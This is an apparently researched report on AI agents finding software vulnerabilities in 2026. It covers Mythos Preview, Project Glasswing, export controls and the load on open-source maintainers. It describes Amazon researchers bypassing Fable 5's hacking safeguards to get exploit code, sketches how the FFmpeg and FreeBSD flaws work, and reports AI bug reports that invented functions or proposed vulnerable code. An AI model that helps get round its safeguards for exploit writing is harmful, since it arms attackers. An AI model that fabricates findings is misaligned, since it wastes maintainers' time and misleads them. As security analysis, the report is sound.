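Another trial found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI used it as a tutor. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays on the day, but had no advantage when they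 wrote unaided the next week.

The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them according to how well they did. Someone looking for software flaws to earn a reward is more like the programmers than the students. The tests also differed, since remembering how gene editing works is not much like finding a mistake in code.

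A tool's design can also encourage learning. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a small randomised trial with 54 participants, compared an ordinary chatbot with two teaching tools that refused to give complete solutions. It reports the largest gains for the teaching tool that also let learners run and debug their own code. Such a tool would have been much less useful to Otto, who wanted to find a flaw by the end of the day.

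### Where future experts get their practice

People in security often learn by doing routine work that AI now does well, such as sorting through alerts. Hack The Box, which found in a competition that agents hindered some weaker teams, warned that automating this work could reduce the future supply of experts, according to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* (2026).

Job advertisements give this worry some support. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) reports that security postings with senior titles in the G7 countries grew 65% in the six months to March 2026, while those with junior titles grew 5.9%. But junior titles make up only 0.7% of all postings, so most entry-level jobs are presumably advertised under other titles.

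The job most like what Otto did is penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission. US postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half in the first nine months of 2026. But Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that 2025 was an exceptional year and that total security postings were only about 4% below their 2024 level. Postings for research roles rose by 26.1%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*.

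Surveys differ on how AI has affected security jobs. In a survey by the professional association ISC2, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hiring for the AI Era*, 56% of security professionals thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year. A survey by the security vendor Barracuda found AI-linked job cuts at 56% of organisations, but Help Net Security's *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (2026) reports that the cuts fell equally on junior and senior staff. The training organisation SANS found relatively few organisations making cuts, according to Help Net Security's *AI can’t fix cybersecurity’s hiring problem* (2026). Beginners probably face a harder job market, but nobody has shown how much of that is due to AI.

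### Learning to check instead of learning to do

One reply is that if agents do the routine work, beginners need to learn a different skill, which is directing the agents and checking their output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* reports that the researchers behind the G7 figures recommend exercises in which students audit agents' output. Directing an AI seems teachable. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers wrote better prompts after an hour with an AI tutor, although the study didn't compare the tutor with other ways of teaching them.

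Checking an AI's work is harder to do without the old skills. The same G7 report argues that nobody can check an AI's reasoning about recorded network traffic without knowing how to read the recording. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who relied on AI did worst at finding errors. More encouragingly, Anand and Idan found that prior knowledge did not predict who gained from AI, but their participants were only studying, while a security team may have to decide whether to shut down a hospital's network.

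Machines can do part of the checking. The system that searched WordPress plugins tested each suspected flaw on a running copy of the software, which removed more than 80% of the false alarms. Yu's team still spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each flaw by hand. The search took 72 hours, and verifying 300 flaws at that rate takes another 150 to 300 hours of skilled work.

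## Searching open-source code with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has run larger searches than the WordPress plugin search, covering open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. By November 2026, its Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The searches are strong evidence that agents can supply large amounts of scarce expertise. It is harder to tell how little expertise a person needs to run such a search, because experienced researchers designed these and paid specialists checked many of the results.

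### One agent for each file

If a hundred agents search the same large program with the same instructions, many of them will find the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues therefore give each agent a different file to focus on. They first have the model score every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. The agents search the files in order, from highest score to lowest. Each agent guesses at a flaw and tests it, and a final agent throws out reports that are mistaken or that describe trivial flaws, such as one that affects one user in a million.

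A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old and let an outsider crash the machine over the network. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which handles video for nearly every major online service, cost about $10,000. These figures cover running the model but not the time people spent checking the findings.

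### What fuzzers miss

Automated searches for software flaws are much older than language models. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program random input until it crashes. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that the company's OSS-Fuzz project, which fuzzes open-source software, had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years.

A fuzzer doesn't need to understand the program, but it rarely produces the very particular input that some flaws require. One flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg was 16 years old and had survived years of fuzzing. A video frame consists of sections called slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 in that table means "no slice". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so this causes no trouble. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets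 the number 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes an empty entry for part of that slice and writes outside its memory. An agent that reads the code can notice the clash and build the frame on purpose. (Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.)

Agents can also use clues that fuzzers don't use. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, fuzzing produced nothing useful. It then read the code's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that needed the same fix.

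Some flaws never cause a crash, so an ordinary fuzzer has nothing to detect. Such flaws made up most of the findings of NOVA, a system built by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. NOVA searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities, according to *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026). Only 4% were memory or calculation errors, the classic targets of fuzzing, or 8% if we include flaws that let an attacker exhaust a machine's resources. The other 92% included flaws that let users take actions they had no permission for, open files they should not reach, or insert their own commands. To recognise such a flaw, an agent has to work out what the program was supposed to allow.

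The 92% partly reflects Unit 42's choice of projects. Only 39 were written in C or C++, the languages where memory errors are common, and those 39 produced 1,925 of the findings. If all the flaws of the kinds fuzzers handle came from these projects, those flaws would make up 58% of the 1,925. Fuzzers would therefore miss a much smaller share of flaws in an operating system than in a typical web application.

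Outsiders also had no way to check NOVA's results. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Unit 42 named no affected project, published no CVE and did not say when it had reported the flaws. NOVA confirmed its own findings by replaying each attack in a clean environment. This is a sensible test, but Palo Alto Networks sells protection against unpatched flaws and so has an interest in reporting many of them.

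### From 500 flaws to 23,019 candidates

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 high-severity flaws in well-tested open-source projects. The model had standard analysis tools but no special instructions for using them. At first, Anthropic's researchers confirmed every flaw and wrote the patches by hand. They brought in outside researchers as the number of flaws grew.

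The next target was the web browser Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found its first flaw after 20 minutes. While Anthropic's researchers were confirming and submitting it, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged the researchers to send everything without checking each crash first.

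Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that all 112 were real bugs. Most were not vulnerabilities, though, so someone at Mozilla still had to work out which ones mattered.

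Opus 4.6 was much worse at turning these flaws into exploits. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two crude exploits, which worked only because the test left out some of the browser's protections. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. Results like this can depend heavily on a few easy bugs. *Against credulous AI hype* notes that Mythos Preview fully succeeded 72% of the time in one exploit test, but nearly always used the same two bugs. Once Anthropic removed them, its full-success rate fell to 4.4%.

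From April, Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave these totals on 22 May:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Mythos Preview | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had assessed | 1,752 |
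| Assessed candidates that were valid | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Assessed candidates that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

People had assessed fewer than 8% of the 23,019 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage, so the total is not a count of vulnerabilities. Anthropic projected that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws, assuming that the flaws still waiting for review would be confirmed at the same rate as those already reviewed.

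The model was better at telling whether a flaw was real than at judging how serious it was. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but in the larger May sample, nearly a third of the valid flaws were below high severity. An organisation that relied on the model's ratings would have treated many less serious flaws as emergencies.

The share of valid findings has held up as the number of findings has grown. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from all of Anthropic's models and judged 94.2% valid, according to Anthropic (2026). But "valid" includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, and maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported.

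Glasswing's partners also searched their own software and, by Anthropic's count, found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Both companies have engineers who know the code and can repair it, so these results are better evidence about experts using AI than about beginners.

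### How much skill the search needed

The best-known evidence about beginners is the single sentence about Anthropic's engineers and their overnight exploit. It says they had "no formal security training", but they may have taught themselves a good deal about security, and an engineer at an AI company knows how to set up an agent. Kudelski Security's question about how many people had tried also remains unanswered.

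Another passage in the same report is better evidence that people can get results beyond their own expertise. The researchers spent several days checking and explaining two attacks that Mythos Preview had written against Linux. One of the attacks had taken the model under a day to write and cost less than $2,000. The researchers warned that they were not kernel developers (specialists in the core of an operating system) and had probably got some of the explanation wrong. They were sure the attacks worked, because running them gave full control of the machine.

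The researchers concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool can confirm them and partly because the team had long experience of exploiting them. They had no such near-perfect check for flaws in a program's logic. Six outside security firms checked 1,862 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, and the other 3,225 went straight to maintainers. The firms reproduced each flaw they checked, reassessed its severity and wrote it up, which a beginner would find much harder than copying the one-paragraph prompt.

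Opinions differ on how much the system around the model matters. Opus 4.6 found its first 500 flaws without a specialised system. But Zou says a single model given a simple request produces too much noise and misses whole types of flaw. NOVA uses separate agents to find flaws, write exploits, argue against each finding and test the fix.

But experts only have to build such a system once. Anthropic now gives qualifying customers the system it uses to map code, run many agents and sort their findings. It also sells a tool, Claude Security, that searches a company's code and proposes repairs. Such software lowers the skill needed to start a search, but its users still have to decide whether to trust a proposed repair to code they may not understand.

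### Could public models have found the same flaws?

The sceptics' main test came from AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the code behind Anthropic's showcase discoveries. One was a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take over certain file servers. The server set aside 96 bytes for data that could be up to 400 bytes long, so an attacker could overwrite the memory beyond that space. All eight models found the problem, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw, which was harder, depended on two numbers being so far apart that subtracting them gave an answer with the wrong sign. One small model worked out the whole attack, but another labelled the code secure.

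Fort had given the models the right piece of code, whereas Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files to find it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE never showed that a cheap model could get the same results by searching a large program. Fort accepts that the test was narrower but argues that a well-designed system can pick out suspicious code and pass it to cheap models piece by piece.

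A follow-up test showed that false alarms are a more serious problem with this plan. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one consistently recognised that it was safe, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that flags all code as flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. If a model finds the one flaw in a program of 10,000 functions but wrongly flags a tenth of the rest, its user also gets about 1,000 false alarms. Fort concludes that cheap models need an expert system around them to filter out false alarms, and AISLE's record suggests that this can work. AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it.

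Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a software library that many programs use to transfer data. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools on it, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than those tools. Curl still had other flaws to find. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE found six of the 18 flaws in a recently disclosed batch, while Mythos Preview found one.

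Money may explain much of Glasswing's success. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reported that the number of high and critical flaws recorded at 21 large organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. The model had a clear lead in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

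In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each model had the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 places where data enters open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 minor crashes and one that was more serious. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes and took complete control of ten programs.

The same number of attempts cost more with Mythos Preview than with Opus, though. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview's successor at less than half as much, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this was still double the price of Opus models. Mythos Preview therefore cost more than four times as much per token as Opus. For the same money, Opus might have caused as many minor crashes, but it would very probably not have taken control of ten programs.

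In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) goes further than the other sceptics and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. He also complains that Anthropic expects people to trust figures they cannot check. That complaint is fair, but the same lack of data makes his denial hard to support. Anthropic's record of its findings has since improved. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed that the FreeBSD flaw was missing from the record. By November, the record included that flaw and dozens of others that anyone can look up.

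Mythos Preview may lower the skill needed even if an expert with a cheap model can match it. AISLE's approach needs specialists to decide which code to show the model and to filter out its mistakes. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) similarly found that public models could handle the main steps, but getting reliable results from them was the hard part. A model that chooses which code to examine and tests its own findings leaves less of this work to its user.

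### Who could use the models

Glasswing's initial partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Besides the usage credits, Anthropic promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations. The project had about 50 partners in May. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, it grew to roughly 200 in June, in more than 15 countries. Security professionals outside the project could apply to use Anthropic's public models without some of the usual restrictions.

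On 9 June, Anthropic released a similarly capable model, Fable 5, to everyone. If someone asks it about hacking, a separate AI system detects the request and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Glasswing's partners got Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards. Anthropic planned a wider scheme for vetted security organisations but gave no date. OpenAI also reserves some of its models' hacking abilities for approved users.

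The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to the law firm, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology.

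The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 among them.

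On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### Does restricted access help defenders?

Anthropic restricted access mainly to gain time. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to fix the most important software before equally capable models became widely available. These fixes can help people who have no access, since a repair to shared code protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic has sent its findings to 680 open-source projects, many more than there are Glasswing partners.

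The time gained is short, however, because by AISI's estimate open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, objects that one company is deciding whose infrastructure gets protection first. Anthropic has limited staff and will overlook things. If it overlooks a flaw in a hospital's software, patients who had no say in the decision will suffer. Fort worries that organisations may put off using AI for security because they think only Mythos is good enough. Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's head of security, told Axios that most companies could start with cheaper models they already had.

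Venables's advice weakens the arguments both for and against restricting access to Mythos Preview. If public models find most of the same flaws, small defenders lose less by being shut out, but the restriction also does less to hold back attackers, who can use those models too. The case for restriction is stronger for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview had a clear lead. Defenders can often repair a flaw without the working exploit an attacker needs, but exploits do help defenders decide which flaws are urgent. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as harmless if the model had not built a working attack.

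Nather's dentist would have had no use for Mythos Preview even with access, because nobody in the office could act on its reports. The restriction matters more to the small company that writes the dentist's software. Its programmers could fix what the model found, but the company is unlikely to be a Glasswing partner, and Fable 5 passes their security questions to an older model. Companies outside the United States also depend on US government decisions. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still working with the government on admitting more partners, and it was unclear whether the European Union would be included.

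## Volunteer maintainers who must check and fix what AI finds

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. In 2025, its security team received about nine reports and enquiries a month. Now it receives as many as 70 a month, according to an article from the project in Infosecurity Magazine. Over 12 months, OpenSSL received a little over 400 vulnerability reports. An experienced engineer had to assess each one, and 43 of them led to a CVE.

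A beginner who submits an AI agent's finding without being able to judge it still needs an expert, and that expert is now the maintainer. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation, says in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that many people who submit reports no longer know enough to answer maintainers' follow-up questions. He estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once.

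### Why a false report can take longer than a true one

OpenSSL says that an incorrect vulnerability report takes about as much expert time as a real one, and sometimes more. One working attack is enough to confirm a flaw, but an engineer refuting a report has to rule out every way an attacker could reach the code.

Suppose a report says that a function writes past the end of its memory when it receives a name longer than 255 characters. The engineer sends the program a long name, and if it crashes, the report is probably right. If nothing happens, the report may still be right, because a long name could reach the function by another route. The engineer then has to find every piece of code that calls the function and check whether it limits the length first. For a library like OpenSSL, some of that code is in other people's programs.

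Even a crash doesn't prove that a library has a vulnerability, because the test may use the library in a way its documentation warns against. In May 2026 the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer library, received a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a Mythos Preview scan. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, explains in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that they spent several hours on the list and found that only one was a real vulnerability. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

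### The hours behind 400 reports

OpenSSL doesn't say how long it spends on each report. At curl, a report takes "hours to days", according to Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The table applies three assumed times per report to OpenSSL's figures. It leaves out the time needed to write and release a fix.

| Assumed expert time per report | 9 reports a month | 70 reports a month | 400 reports a year |
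|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4.5 hours | 35 hours | 200 hours |
| 4 hours | 36 hours | 280 hours | 1,600 hours |
| 2 working days (16 hours) | 144 hours | 1,120 hours | 6,400 hours |

If each report takes four hours, which seems a reasonable middle estimate, the work has grown from about one week of one person's time each month to nearly two full-time jobs, and the year's reports took about 37 hours for every CVE. The monthly figures are somewhat too high because they include enquiries as well as reports. But four hours may be too low for a difficult report. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that assessing one usually involved several members of curl's seven-person security team.

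The 30-minute figure comes from Contrast, a security company that Stenberg quotes in the talk. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

Many reports that don't lead to a CVE still identify ordinary bugs, so the time maintainers spend on them isn't all wasted. At curl, about 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 identified such bugs.

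### Why curl and Google stopped paying for reports

Curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, on 1 February 2026, after a year of worsening problems with junk reports. Some AI-written reports described functions that didn't exist and included invented output from debugging tools. Stenberg didn't know whether ending the payments would be enough to stop the junk reports.

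Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem by April. Maintainers were confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024, before AI reports became common. A larger share of the rest described real bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring everything involving AI, as some curl users still urge, would leave users exposed to real flaws. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI, and they were typically accurate. Stenberg particularly likes the working demonstrations that come with them, which used to be a hard part of a researcher's job and now take "a prompt or two" to produce. But Stenberg also finds the reports far too long and says that models, like human reporters, are bad at telling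 a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Curl's policy now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words.

Models improved at about the time curl stopped paying for reports, so it is hard to say which change got rid of the junk reports. Google's experience suggests that better models alone were not enough. Google runs a reward programme for its own open-source software, such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for these products because of a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google will give an update in early 2027 and is directing researchers to other programmes until then, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

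A likely explanation is that a reward makes it worthwhile to submit findings without checking them. If each submission takes almost no effort, a person can make money even when most of them are wrong, while reviewers spend their time checking them. But the comparison is loose, because Google's programme covers many projects and curl is only one.

Google paused only part of its open-source bug bounty program. It still accepts reports about its supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026). Intel suspended its bounty too, but didn't confirm that AI was the reason. The Internet Bug Bounty had already paused new submissions because of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek.

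Correct reports can also waste time. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools keep reporting the same flaws. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that some of these flaws had already been fixed.

### Too many good reports

In May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg was spending nearly every working day on them, on top of a normal 50-hour week that already included late nights, and Stenberg's wife was worried about the hours for the first time. The project then closed to vulnerability reports throughout July, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) later called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while".

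The relief was temporary. In October curl received about ten reports a day over one weekend and the days after it, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). An emergency over a flaw in PHP, a language many websites use, happened the same week. People were also proposing more AI-assisted code changes to curl. Stenberg suspected that some of them didn't understand what their agents had produced, and curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

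Curl changed its rules again on 26 October. Anyone reporting a low- or medium-severity vulnerability must now do so in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix it. More serious ones stay private. More than 90% of the reports in recent years were of low or medium severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use the minor flaws, but sees no way to avoid it.

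Curl can't simply drop the minor flaws, because if it refuses to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue it. Many of the new reports describe strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Others describe failures that happen every time, so any programmer would notice them at once. Stenberg now wants to reject more of these reports.

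A batch of reports from Anthropic shows how much depends on where maintainers draw this line. In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
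| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%. That is close to the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic's outside reviewers have judged valid. But only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. The findings could be useful for improving the code, but anyone who needs to know which problems are dangerous would have to do most of the sorting themselves.

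The completely wrong finding recommended replacing correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability it warned about. A beginner who trusted the suggestion would have made curl less safe. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved on 18 November. Stenberg may take curl out of the service if the findings remain so trivial.

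AISLE, the company that tested small models on Anthropic's discoveries, has had a better reception. It sent curl 29 findings in August, and 28 were valid. AISLE (2026) says in a press release that it found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities curl fixed in its October release. The company chose which results to advertise, but Stenberg also praises its work on curl and says "a team of skilled humans" backs up the findings. AISLE supplied the expertise, so the maintainers had less checking to do.

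Stenberg reports that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. In May, the total for its whole history had been 188. None of the vulnerabilities found in the previous two years was of high severity, so each new report may add little safety. But curl is unusually well tested. Stenberg expects projects that have never used AI tools on their code to find huge numbers of flaws, and some of those will presumably be more severe.

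### 5,087 reports and 629 patches

Anthropic's dashboard shows that the company had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November 2026, and that only 629 of them (about one in eight) had a known patch. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, leaving 1,452 without a reply.

The gap of 4,458 may overstate how many dangerous holes remain open. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false positives. Others describe real flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The list also includes findings that Anthropic logged on 31 October, two days before the count, which was too recent to expect patches for all of them.

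If maintainers judged only 11% of the 5,087 reports to be vulnerabilities, the rate at curl, there would be about 565, fewer than the number of flaws already patched. The true figure is probably much higher, because curl is so well tested and Anthropic says it gives priority to high and critical flaws. The number of dangerous flaws still open is very uncertain without the maintainers' verdicts on the other projects.

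Anthropic counted the 629 flaws as patched once the projects released fixes, whether or not anyone had installed them.

In these figures, checking and fixing lag far behind finding, and part of the delay comes before a maintainer sees anything. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Somebody had already reported some of the others, and Anthropic says it hasn't yet sent many more because of limited capacity.

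### Attempts to supply the missing labour

One remedy is to check AI findings before they reach maintainers. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and its owner, Microsoft, tried this in a pilot called Codename MDASH. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects, an average of about 16 each. If there were at least 2,000 findings, fewer than one in 20 became a report. This clearly saved maintainers work, but two large companies had to do the filtering, and the number of reports doesn't show how many flaws the projects fixed.

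IBM's Jamie Thomas proposes giving maintainers AI tools that remove duplicate reports, reject false ones and pick out urgent ones. These tools could help a lot with duplicates on the Linux list. They would help less with borderline cases, since models are poor at judging which bugs matter for security.

Another option is to teach developers to search their own code for flaws. OpenSSF (2026) released a free guide in October, with an online course to follow. OpenSSF advises developers to start with a short prompt and a reasonably good model, and to run the search several times because a single run misses flaws. It also recommends finding and confirming flaws in separate steps, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities.

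AI patches often fix a symptom instead of its cause, or break something else, so the guide requires automated tests and a human reviewer before anyone accepts one. Agents that write patches may therefore move more of the work to reviewers. A developer who finds a flaw in their own code at least knows what the code is for, but a stranger using an agent may not.

More money would let projects pay more reviewers. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million for open-source security in March 2026, to be managed by OpenSSF and a sister project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem and that OpenSSF's help with triage was also needed. GitHub has a separate $5.5 million fund for security work. As a result, 138 projects have registered 191 new vulnerabilities,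 according to ZDNet Korea's report on GitHub's support for maintainers. The fund pays for better security, but those vulnerabilities also give maintainers more work.

Ordinary sponsorship gives maintainers little money. GitHub's sponsorship scheme has passed on more than $100 million since 2019, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source maintainers still work underfunded as sponsorship crosses $100 million* (2026). It supports over 70,000 maintainers and organisations, so the average is roughly $1,400 each over seven years. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, in which six in ten called themselves unpaid hobbyists and over a third had considered quitting.

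Funding is also very uneven. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292.2 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer labour and sponsorship, took in $2.4 million. The $4 million that Anthropic promised to open-source security organisations is more than Apache's 2024 revenue. Curl belongs to no foundation. It pays for some of its developers' time by selling support contracts, and Stenberg doesn't expect the companies that use it for free to start paying.

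In 2014 a serious flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to how few people maintained the OpenSSL library, and industry funding followed. In its article, the project worries that companies are forgetting this lesson. It praises Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that invests in open-source software and has supported the OpenSSL Foundation. Stenberg admits to some envy of projects that got the money to hire full-time engineers after a disastrous bug.

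### Hospitals, councils and water utilities

Several other people may have to act before a hospital can install a patch for curl. Suppose the hospital's appointment system includes a reporting tool that uses curl. The tool's developers have to release a version with the repaired curl. The company that sells the appointment system then has to release a version with the updated tool, which the hospital has to install. A delay at any step leaves the hospital exposed for longer.

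The hospital may not even know that it uses curl. Help Net Security reports that most open-source applications don't come with a list of their components, despite American and European rules. Some components will never get a patch. The software company Sonatype found that up to 15% of the open-source components businesses rely on have been abandoned, according to IT Brew.

The figures from OpenSSL, curl and Anthropic count reports and patches, so they don't show whether AI has made protection affordable for any hospital, council or water utility. They do suggest that scanning has become cheaper. A council with one IT employee could probably afford a scan like the $315 one that Contrast Security described, but that employee would then need 1,780 hours, most of a working year, to check the findings, and would still depend on suppliers to fix any flaws in their products.

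Small organisations gain most from AI finding flaws when their suppliers' products update automatically. If staff have to install the updates themselves, each discovery adds to their work. Stenberg complains that trivial CVEs make work for "a whole world that has to act on them", and a council with one IT employee has the least time to work out which are trivial.

Stenberg expects attackers to do well until projects catch up, and thinks users will take even longer to install fixes than maintainers take to write them.

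## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the race to patch

About 70% of websites run on PHP, the programming language behind WordPress. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server without a password. Security experts had found both with the help of AI. By that evening, attackers had tried to exploit the flaws millions of times, but a month later investigators had publicly confirmed only a small number of break-ins.

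### A weakness nobody knew how to exploit

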